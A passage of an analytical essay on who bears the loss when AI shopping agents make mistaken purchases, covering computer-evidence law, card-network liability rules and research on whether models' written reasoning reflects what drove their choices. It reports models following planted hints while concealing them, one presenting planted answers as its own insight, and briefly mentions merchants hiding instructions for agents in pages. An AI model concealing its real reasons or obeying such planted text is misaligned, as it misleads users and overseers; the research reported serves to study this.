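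Nicole Owens, a federal defender, gave the committee an example that suggests a better dividing line. Software that only copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, but an AI tool that looks for patterns in the copied data and infers relationships between people does work that an expert would normally do. Similarly, a log of the pages an agent opened is close to a copy of events, while an explanation of how the agent interpreted those pages is an inference, whether a person or a machine supplies it.

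### Section 69 and the Post Office convictions

England and Wales once required proof that a computer was working before a criminal court could rely on its output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts it stated unless the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to believe improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

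This requirement could be fairly easy to satisfy in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on till rolls to show that the shop had no record of a sale. The House of Lords held that the witness did not have to be a computer expert, and that a store detective familiar with the tills could give the necessary evidence.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section missed the main source of error, people entering the wrong data, and could be very hard to satisfy when the computer belonged to somebody else. Parliament repealed it through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, having already dropped similar conditions for civil cases in 1995.

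Under an older common-law presumption, courts assume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, calls the presumption rebuttable, but a defendant can defeat it only by first finding some evidence of a fault.

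Many of the sub-postmasters who ran Post Office branches could not find that evidence. They used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) links Horizon's failures to more than 700 prosecutions.

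Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the records that could have exposed the faults in Horizon. In 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters brought a civil claim, the High Court found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and described its original version as "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

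The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew was central, and section 69 might have done little to help if a court had accepted a routine assurance from a branch auditor. The same weakness could affect certificates for agents' logs, because an engineer can sign hundreds of identical statements without checking the disputed purchase.

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reported that the review would consider requiring prosecutors to prove that software worked, and that the ministry warned this could affect the speed of prosecutions. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) describes the wrongful convictions as a stark demonstration of the presumption's limits.

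The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The Starmer government, which opened it, left office in 2026, and the ministry's page still lists the call as closed, with no outcome. Even if reform followed, it would not affect ordinary shopping disputes, because the review concerns only criminal proceedings.

Horizon was wrong because it had faults, but a language model can produce a false explanation even when it is working normally, so the presumption fits it poorly. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, from academics who study AI in criminal justice, argues that section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are both outdated for systems with probabilistic, uncertain outputs. A court could correctly presume that the shopping agent was working normally on the day of the purchase and still not know whether "best rated" was the real reason for its choice.

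### Laws that presume dates and records accurate

Some laws direct courts to trust particular features of an electronic record, but only when the service or method used meets set conditions. These presumptions are narrower than the British one.

The EU's eIDAS Regulation governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services. Under Article 41, a qualified electronic timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the attached data is unaltered. A timestamp is qualified if it comes from a supervised provider and meets the regulation's technical requirements. An ordinary timestamp can still be evidence, but the party relying on it doesn't get the presumption.

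A 2024 amendment gave similar treatment to qualified electronic ledgers, which store entries in sequence and make later changes detectable. Courts must presume that the entries are intact and in chronological order unless the other side proves otherwise.

If the agent provider had put a qualified timestamp on the headphones log at the time of purchase, the shopper would have trouble arguing that the provider wrote the log later. The presumption would also cover the reasoning trace, but only the fact that the text existed in that form at that time, not whether it was true. If the agent had wrongly written in the trace that the merchant accepted returns, the timestamp would help prove that it made the mistake before it bought the headphones.

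A qualified timestamp adds even less to an explanation produced after the fact. A timestamp from 9 December would prove that the agent produced its explanation a week after the purchase, which is a reason to trust the explanation less.

Under a 2016 Vermont law, courts presume that a properly certified record on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, is authentic and correctly dated. The law explicitly excludes the truth of the record's contents from this presumption. A provider that advertises its agent's explanations as "secured on a blockchain" is therefore only describing how they are stored.

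### Disputes outside the rules of evidence

Almost none of these court rules apply in the forums that would normally handle a $189 dispute. Card networks use their own rulebooks. In England, the small claims track is informal and not bound by the strict rules of evidence. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and other financial firms, can accept evidence that a court would exclude. US small claims courts generally relax the rules too.

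The reasons behind the rules still matter before an ombudsman. An explanation written after a complaint is just as likely to be self-serving there as in court. No earlier rule has kept it out, so the ombudsman has to account for that risk when deciding how much weight to give the explanation.

A bank analyst could apply much of this in a few minutes. The analyst can compare the dates of the explanation and the complaint, ask for the question that prompted the explanation, and look for confirmation in the log. If the agent provider supplied the explanation, the analyst can also ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent. These checks require no technical knowledge of language models, but someone may have to request records that are not in the file.

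Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the law offers too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. A shopper in a chargeback has even fewer, and usually can't inspect the agent or rerun the purchase, so caution is more important in these informal decisions. Roth also warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that algorithmic tools can appear more reliable than they are because they seem objective, and a hurried analyst probably isn't immune to that impression.

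### What testing would cost

Full testing in each case would be far too expensive. An expert who charged $400 an hour and spent ten hours examining the agent would bill $4,000, about 21 times the price of the headphones. A US issuer spends roughly $10 on a dispute, which would pay for 90 seconds of that expert's time. English small claims courts allow expert evidence only with permission, and the winner can recover at most £750 for an expert's fees, which is several times the sum in dispute.

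The provider can spread the cost of testing by testing the system once and using the results in many disputes. If a test programme costs $200,000 and the agent makes two million purchases before the provider replaces the model, testing costs ten cents per purchase. The provider could give banks a short summary of the results, prepared by an independent laboratory, so that analysts would not have to repeat the tests.

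Similarly, the evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn want opponents to be able to examine standardised processes directly instead of relying so heavily on live witnesses. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to them, agrees that the law relies too heavily on live testimony, but objects to treating courtroom safeguards as a waste of time whenever a standard process produces the evidence. General tests can show how often a system is wrong, but not whether something went wrong in a particular case. A shopper should therefore still be able to point to a missing page or an impossible time in the log.

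A test programme for an action log is fairly simple to design. Testers can set up purchases in an artificial shop, where they know exactly which pages the agent opened and what it ordered, and compare the log with those facts. If they check 300 representative purchases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of purchases produce a faulty log. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 purchases without an error. They would have to repeat the tests after any significant change to the logging software.

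The same test is much harder to run on "It was the best rated". Testers can easily check the rating, but to test the explanation they also need an independent way to find out why the agent chose that pair.

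## The case for assigning the loss by rule, whatever the agent's reasons

Some people would fix in advance who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, so that nobody has to find out why the agent chose it. A fixed rule will sometimes charge the wrong party. Its supporters accept this in small disputes because finding the right party can cost more than the purchase, and the agent's explanation may be false anyway.

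US merchants already spend more on handling the average chargeback than the sum in dispute, and few of them examine a model's reasoning. A refund moves money from the merchant to the shopper, but the money spent deciding the dispute is gone whoever wins. Investigating the agent's reasons is therefore worth paying for mainly if it improves later purchases. It could do so, for example, by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented the mistake, but an unreliable explanation is poor evidence of who that was.

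The argument for assigning the loss by rule weakens as the sum grows. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered. Paying for a few hours of an expert's time might be worthwhile in that case, though it never would be in a dispute over headphones.

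### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

The usual principle for such a rule is that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this principle for accident law in 1970, and Wagman suggests using it to settle in advance who pays for agents' mistakes.

Suppose agents overlook a return condition in one purchase out of 500, and each mistake costs $50, for an average loss of ten cents per purchase. The agent provider could add an automatic check that catches these mistakes for five cents per purchase. The shopper could read the return terms instead, but two minutes of a person's time at $15 an hour comes to 50 cents. Only the provider's check costs less than the loss it prevents. A provider that has to pay for the mistakes saves money by installing the check. If the shopper pays, the provider saves five cents per purchase by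 leaving it out, unless enough customers notice and go elsewhere.

Which party could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost depends on the mistake. A shopper who forgot to mention returns could have added one word to the request, and a merchant that hid the final-sale notice could have put it where it would be seen. Wagman adds two other candidates, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment. A workable rule therefore has to sort mistakes into a few types, using facts that are easy to check.

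Card networks assigned losses by rule when they moved to chip cards. A thief could copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit, and the bank that issued the original card usually bore the loss when the thief used the counterfeit in a shop. In October 2015 the networks changed the rule for most US shops. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only swipe it, the loss moved to the shop's side. If the shop had a chip terminal and the bank had not issued a chip card, the bank still paid. The rule applied regardless of why the cashier swiped the card. Wagman credits the change with creating a powerful incentive to upgrade.

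The chip in a payment card was a known remedy, and anyone could see which side lacked it, but no equivalent device stops a shopping agent's language model from misreading a request. The nearest parallel is a narrower duty, such as sending the shopper's conditions with the order or checking them against the merchant's terms. A rule could assign the loss to whichever company skipped that step.

### Cardholder, card company or agent provider

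American Express announced its Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026 and called it the first commitment of its kind. The company would protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives the main terms:

- The card must be a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent must have registered with American Express and must use its developer kit.
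- American Express must have received the purchase intent, authenticated by the cardholder, from the agent.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges the cardholder directly incurs because of the error. American Express may refuse a claim if it is fraudulent or if the intent was subjective (its examples are "best" and "really nice"). It may also change the terms at any time.

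American Express's protection against incorrect AI purchases may not be in force yet. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering such protection. But the company's terms describe something it will do "in the future", with full conditions to follow. When American Express announced the protection, it was still developing the registration service that the protection requires. Cardholders should look for the full conditions before relying on it.

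American Express cards now work with an agent. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that OpenAI's wallet is the company's first integration of this kind and carries the card's existing benefits and protections. The report does not mention Agent Purchase Protection. The new cover might add little to the wallet for now, because users still approve each purchase, which creates a record of what they authorised (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). If the approved basket counts as the authenticated intent, the agent can hardly deviate from it. The protection would matter much more once people approve an instruction and leave the agent to buy. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

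Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent provider does, and Kiplinger warns shoppers that banks generally take the same view. That position may come under pressure. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair. Wagman notes that every company involved would prefer somebody else to bear the loss. That is a reason to be wary of rules the industry writes for itself, such as Visa's, which cardholders do not help to write.

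A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). This was a panellist's opinion and binds nobody. The chargeback process also has no step that passes the loss to the provider, so one would have to be added. Card networks could do this by requiring providers to reimburse issuers as a condition of joining their agent programmes.

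Some US law already pushes companies in this direction. Stern and Greenwood write in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have enacted, lets a customer reverse a purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. They add that no contract can remove this right. A provider can protect itself by letting customers review and correct an order before it becomes final. But the section refers to errors a person makes when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, so a court might not apply it when the shopper's own agent makes the mistake. Stern and Greenwood call the section's effects largely untested.

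PayPal does not set out a separate rule for who bears the loss when an agent makes a purchase. In its guidance on agent purchases, it tells sellers that it "does not assess AI intent or behavior". It reviews whether the customer authorised the payment, whether the item arrived and whether the dispute is eligible. In practice, the shopper bears the loss from most agent mistakes, because an agent that misreads a request usually still places an authorised order that the merchant delivers.

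### The headphones under each rule

Suppose the shopper authenticated a standing instruction to buy returnable headphones for under $200, and the agent then bought the $189 final-sale pair without asking again.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | What somebody must prove | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's cardholder rule | The shopper | The order came from the shopper's agent | Shoppers set tight limits or approve each order |
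| PayPal's review of outcomes | Usually the shopper | Authorisation, delivery and eligibility | Merchants keep good delivery records |
| American Express's protection | American Express, if the claim qualifies | The authenticated instruction, the final-sale order and the agent's registration | Shoppers choose registered agents and state exact conditions |
| Liability for the agent provider | The agent provider | The instruction and the final-sale order | Providers check return terms before buying |

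Under the last two rules, the shopper recovers the money whatever caused the agent's mistake, because the instruction required the purchase to be returnable and the merchant did not allow returns. The agent's explanation that "It was the best rated" does not affect the outcome, even if it is true. The bank needs reliable evidence of the instruction and the purchase, but does not need to read the agent's rationale.

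Visa's rule requires even less evidence, because the cardholder is responsible for everything the agent does, whatever the instructions were. It is the cheapest of the four rules to run. But it puts the loss on a person who used an agent to avoid reading return policies, and it gives the provider, which is best placed to fix the agent, little reason to do so. If providers can prevent these mistakes as cheaply as the earlier figures assume, saving a few dollars of a bank's time does not justify these drawbacks.

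American Express's requirement to attempt a return would have little effect in the headphones case because the merchant refuses returns. The terms also don't specify who keeps the goods after a refund. A shopper who could keep a working pair and recover the $189 would gain a lot from the mistake.

A rule based on departures from instructions also has to define what counts as a departure. *AI Concierge Services*, a blog post from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a traveller who asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples. The agent books one in Naples, Florida, although the traveller's flight goes to Rome. A simple comparison of fields would find no error because the booking matches the word "Naples" in the request, but any person who saw both bookings would notice the mistake.

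Morgan Lewis advises companies to define what counts as an error, how to verify it, how soon the customer must report it and which extra costs they will cover. They also need a process for handling ambiguous instructions. American Express can refuse claims based on subjective instructions, which keeps its own costs predictable but leaves the shopper with the loss. A rule could instead assign the loss to the agent provider when an instruction is truly ambiguous, because its agent could have asked which Naples the traveller meant. A bank analyst could apply that rule by reading the request and the order, again without the agent's explanation.

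### False claims

A promise to refund mistakes will attract people who merely regret a purchase. In its notice *2026 the Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, the Merchant Risk Council, an association of merchants, predicts that disputes will mix real agent errors with confusion and buyer's remorse, and warns of many more chargebacks. PayPal says software may also file false claims automatically and in large numbers.

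Recording the shopper's instructions before the purchase prevents the simplest false claim, because the shopper cannot add "returnable" afterwards. Requiring the shopper to attempt a return discourages other false claims. Reading the agent's reasons would do little more to prevent false claims, since a log of the agent's mistake does not show whether the shopper minded at the time.

A dishonest shopper could still deliberately include a condition that agents often miss, then keep the goods after the refund. Requiring the shopper to hand over the goods would remove most of the profit. A bank can also notice a customer whose agents make mistakes unusually often.

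### Careless providers and higher prices

If American Express reimburses the shopper, the agent's provider may lose a reason to improve its product. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, said that agents will get better over time and that confident customers will bring more transactions (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). This explains why American Express might accept the cost, but not why any particular provider would spend money to reduce errors.

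A better reply is that the company controls which agents can register. It could remove agents that cause too many claims, or charge their providers for the losses. Banks can restrict access. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. Charging the provider directly would be simpler, but it may make shoppers careless about their instructions. Refunding shoppers only when the agent departs from those instructions limits that problem, because a shopper who leaves out a condition gets no refund.

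Providers would also have to recover the cost of refunds through fees. If a provider paid $60 on one purchase in 100, it would need 60 cents per purchase. At one in ten it would need $6, which few people would pay for help with a $20 order. Nobody has published claim rates for agents, but the high failure rates in Visa's shopping benchmark make the one-in-ten case hard to rule out. Providers might respond sensibly by asking customers before buying final-sale goods, or they might overreact by withdrawing from whole categories of shopping.

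These costs exist under Visa's rule too, but they fall on the shoppers whose agents go wrong. Fees would spread them over everyone, so people who write careful instructions would subsidise people who don't. Wagman sees an advantage in making one party clearly responsible, because insurers can then price the risk. An agent with a low error rate would cost less to insure and could charge less.

### Learning why agents fail

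Deciding disputes without ever asking for reasons could leave faulty agents uncorrected. If 500 shoppers receive refunds for final-sale goods and nobody investigates, the agent will make the same mistake with the next customer.

The choice of who pays affects whether anyone investigates the cause of the losses. A provider that has to fund 500 refunds has good reason to find their common cause, and it has the agent's software and can rerun the purchases. Studying the 500 cases together will usually teach it more than arguing over one. The reasoning traces may help even if they are too unreliable to decide a dispute, because an engineer can treat a trace as a clue and test it. American Express would see the pattern of claims but might need the provider's help to explain it. If individual shoppers bear the losses, each has lost too little to investigate, and the provider has less reason to.

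A merchant that hides instructions for agents in its pages is a harder problem, because it would keep the proceeds of the sale while American Express or the provider refunded the shopper's $189. The company that paid would have to notice that many claims involved the same merchant, then inspect the pages its agents had read. It could do this after refunding the shoppers, and recover the money for all the purchases from the merchant at once.

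## Whether the stated reason is what produced the purchase

The agent's stated reason for buying the $189 headphones was that they were the best rated. Researchers test explanations like this one by adding something to a model's input, confirming that it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

For the headphones, a tester could show the agent the same search results twice, with the $189 pair listed first one time and last the other. If the agent buys the pair only when it comes first, the listing order changed its decision, and an explanation that cites the rating but omits the order is unfaithful.

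### Tests that plant a cause

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team gave models prompts with features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of correct answers or a suggestion from an authority. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

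Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes the result as a measure of how much a model depends on its written reasoning. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. Lanham's group found that this dependence varied greatly from task to task.

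In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that write out reasoning before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning disclosed this 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Training that rewarded models for exploiting hints increased their use of hints, but their reasoning disclosed that use in fewer than 2% of cases.

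Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked at ordinary prompts and found unfaithful reasoning there too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-5.2 in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The model was asked what a vehicle should do if staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle should have led it to stay on course both times.

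### What newer models disclose

Young repeated Chen's design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young kept the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and had another AI model judge whether the reasoning showed that the first model had relied on the hint.

The reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size was a poor predictor. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double Chen's figure for a model of the same name, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the model and the test are also named.

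Disclosure rates also varied by the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that offered a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Of these, the professor hint is the most similar to an expert's endorsement on a product page.

Young's sixth hint is the most relevant to the headphones because it moved the target answer to first place without adding any text. It swayed the models less often than any other hint. Young also left it out of the 69.7% disclosure rate because it is hard to judge whether a text acknowledges a change in order. The best recent disclosure rate therefore doesn't cover position, which is the influence a shopper would most suspect in a sponsored listing.

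Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each model could already answer correctly. The metadata around each question contained a wrong answer as a hint, and every model followed it more often than chance would explain. After subtracting how often a model chose that answer anyway, the rate of following the hint without saying so was 3 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. The models most likely to follow the hint were not the ones most likely to conceal that they had done so.

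Training may affect how candid a model is. Dhoot and colleagues examined one family of models, OLMo-3, at several stages of training. After an early stage, the model often wrote that it was deferring to the planted answer even though its own calculation disagreed. After a later stage, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, it followed the planted answer less often, but when it did, it concealed this 57% of the time, up from 43%. It tended to work out a justification for the planted answer and present it as its own insight. A provider that trains an agent to give explanations customers like could produce the same effect, though results from one family can't show that this is common.

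Newer models do not necessarily disclose more. OpenAI's Dots agents, which can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, launched on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's traces are shorter than its predecessor's and more often empty or nearly empty. In a test on health questions, a planted change shifted the model's answers while the trace contained "an independent-looking rationale", although nobody had told the model to hide anything. Most of the difference from the earlier model disappeared with longer traces, but not in that test.

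Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, a justification that leaves out what decided the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others. Producing the text may help the model compute without describing the computation, or the model may encode information in its wording that an ordinary reader would miss. Each kind requires different tests, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set. A bank comparing two agents' traces would have no common score.

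### When a model has to write its reasoning down

In all these tests, a model could use the simple hints without writing anything. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that traces become much more informative when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. A language model produces text in small pieces and can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece. If a task exceeds that limit, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which a reader can follow.

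Emmons's group compared hints that gave a wrong answer outright with hints that made the model calculate it. One of the complex hints gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. With X as 23 and D as 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. Google's Gemini models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They seldom followed the complex ones, and often showed the calculation when they did.

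Dhoot and colleagues found much the same across their 11 models. Most followed complex hints without disclosing them about as often as expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always showed its working. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, whose rate of undisclosed hint-following was 17 percentage points above chance, although its hints used a different kind of puzzle. The experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't use complex hints silently or were just less willing to act on a hint once they had written it out.

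The evaluation group METR also thinks people have drawn too bleak a conclusion from the hint tests. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it examines whether traces contain enough information to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of treating it as the model's account of its reasons, and a scratchpad can omit a great deal while still being accurate about what it contains.

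Other critics object to how researchers score the tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it is too strict to count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint, because this assumes that a model's computation could be written out as a neat series of steps. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes Turpin's experiment as refuting a naive picture in which a question leads to reasoning, which leads to the answer.

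These objections are good reasons to rely on what a trace contains, such as a reference to the final-sale notice, but much weaker reasons to rely on what it leaves out. A merchant who argues that the sponsored position played no part because the trace never mentions it is assuming that the trace is complete, which neither METR nor the other critics claim.

### Whether choosing headphones needs written reasoning

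An experiment with headphones suggests that AI models don't need to write out their reasoning to make a simple choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two similar pairs of headphones and told them to reply with only "Left" or "Right". Their choices still varied systematically with price and sellers' wording. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helps substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems, which do not include weighing a rating against a brand.

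Some shopping requests require an agent to do calculations, such as converting currencies, adding delivery charges and checking whether a 30-day return period lasts until a birthday. It would be harder for the model to do all that without writing out the steps, so a reader can expect to find them and can check the arithmetic.

Models differ in how much reasoning they need to write out to complete a task. In tests by Dhoot and colleagues, most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. This year's shopping agent may therefore not need to write out its reasoning for a task that required last year's agent to do so.

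Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. In every combination of model and puzzle type that Dhoot and colleagues tested, models followed a calculated hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, including on puzzles they could solve without writing. The researchers suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that different training could remove it. A trace of the headphones purchase may therefore reveal a lot about the steps the agent took, such as reading a page or comparing two prices, but little about why it preferred one acceptable pair to another.

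### Traces, summaries and later explanations

Disclosure rates for traces do not apply to everything a model writes. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The keyword search is cruder than the judging behind the 69.7%, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

The models in Young's study were answering exam questions and were not asked to explain themselves, so their final answers are most like the message a shopping agent sends after an order, with a short reason attached. An agent might disclose more if the shopper asked it directly. The results for GPT-6 Astra also show that the trace does not always disclose more than the final answer. On the health questions where its traces did not reveal the influence of the planted change, its final answers cited that change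 more often than its predecessor's final answers did.

Many providers show customers a summary instead of the raw trace. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the original. Competitors could use raw traces to train their own models, and a trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a summary can omit what the trace disclosed. If a trace discloses an influence 70% of the time and the summary keeps that detail 70% of the time, a reader of the summary will learn of the influence in only 49% of cases. Someone deciding a dispute therefore needs to know whether they have the raw trace or a summary.

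*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that explanations written on request reflect genuine introspection, partly because models can shape their answers to please the user. The strongest contrary evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next.

In one study, researchers gave 18 models cases such as a patient's profile and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the patient had heart disease, with an explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations from every model improved the predictions, removing between 11% and 37% of the errors. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when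 those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own decisions that other models lack.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For leading models, the share was mostly between 6% and 8%. The models wrote these explanations alongside their answers, while they still had access to the case. A shopping agent explaining a purchase three weeks later may have neither the product page nor its own trace, so a shopper would probably see a smaller improvement than the 11% to 37% found here.

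### What sways a shopping agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure what affects an agent's choices. Each page had eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, so they could separate the effect of each from the quality of the product.

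The table uses the paper's results for a listing that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the top row and the higher price follow from the published estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
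| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Raise the price by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product, but a seller who pays for a listing usually also gets a better position, which has the opposite effect. On these estimates, if a listing moved to the top row and carried the label, its chance of being chosen would rise from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 but only to about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shopper who suspects that the agent bought the headphones because they were sponsored therefore has reason to ask where the listing appeared and which model the agent used.

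The models also differed in which column they chose from most often. Telling them to ignore position did little to change this, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of products instead of a web page.

Later experiments confirm that agents are easy to sway, though how much depends on the model and the wording. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and compared the models with people. Product order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points and persuasive messages by 9.9, while some effects on agents exceeded 90 points. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where AI agents buy from AI sellers, agents were strongly biased toward the first offer they received.

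Buecheler and colleagues measured in dollars how much a seller's wording can influence a model's choice. They added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For each of six kinds of wording, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $189 headphones, that is between about $3 and $40.

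Some influences on an agent's choice come from preferences already in the model. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found strong preferences for particular sources and brands, especially in large models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) isolated this effect by swapping the names of sources while leaving the content unchanged. An agent with such a preference could choose a famous brand and cite its rating as the reason, which would be convincing because famous brands often have good ratings.

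If the shopper approves each purchase, the agent's explanation may help cause the sale, whether or not it reflects why the agent chose the product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes Salvi and colleagues' experiments with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more of them to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did.

The next step is to compare the reasons agents give with the influences researchers measured. Allouah and colleagues could have done this, because their prompt told each agent to explain which factors influenced its decision, but their main analysis measures what influenced the choices without comparing it with those explanations. Buecheler and colleagues collected no reasons. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, but not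 to shopping. Until someone makes the comparison for shopping agents, whoever decides a dispute has to rely on disclosure rates measured on exam questions.

### What a disclosure or a silence is worth

Suppose a decider thinks there is a 50% chance that the position of the headphones tipped the agent's choice. In 200 purchases like this one, position would have tipped 100. At Young's overall disclosure rate, about 70 of those 100 traces would mention position and 30 would not. If models never invent an influence, none of the other 100 traces would mention it. Of the 130 traces that don't mention position, 30 come from purchases it tipped, so the lack of a mention lowers the estimate from 50% to about 23%.

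| Measured disclosure rate | Estimate after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 25% (Chen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces) | 43% |
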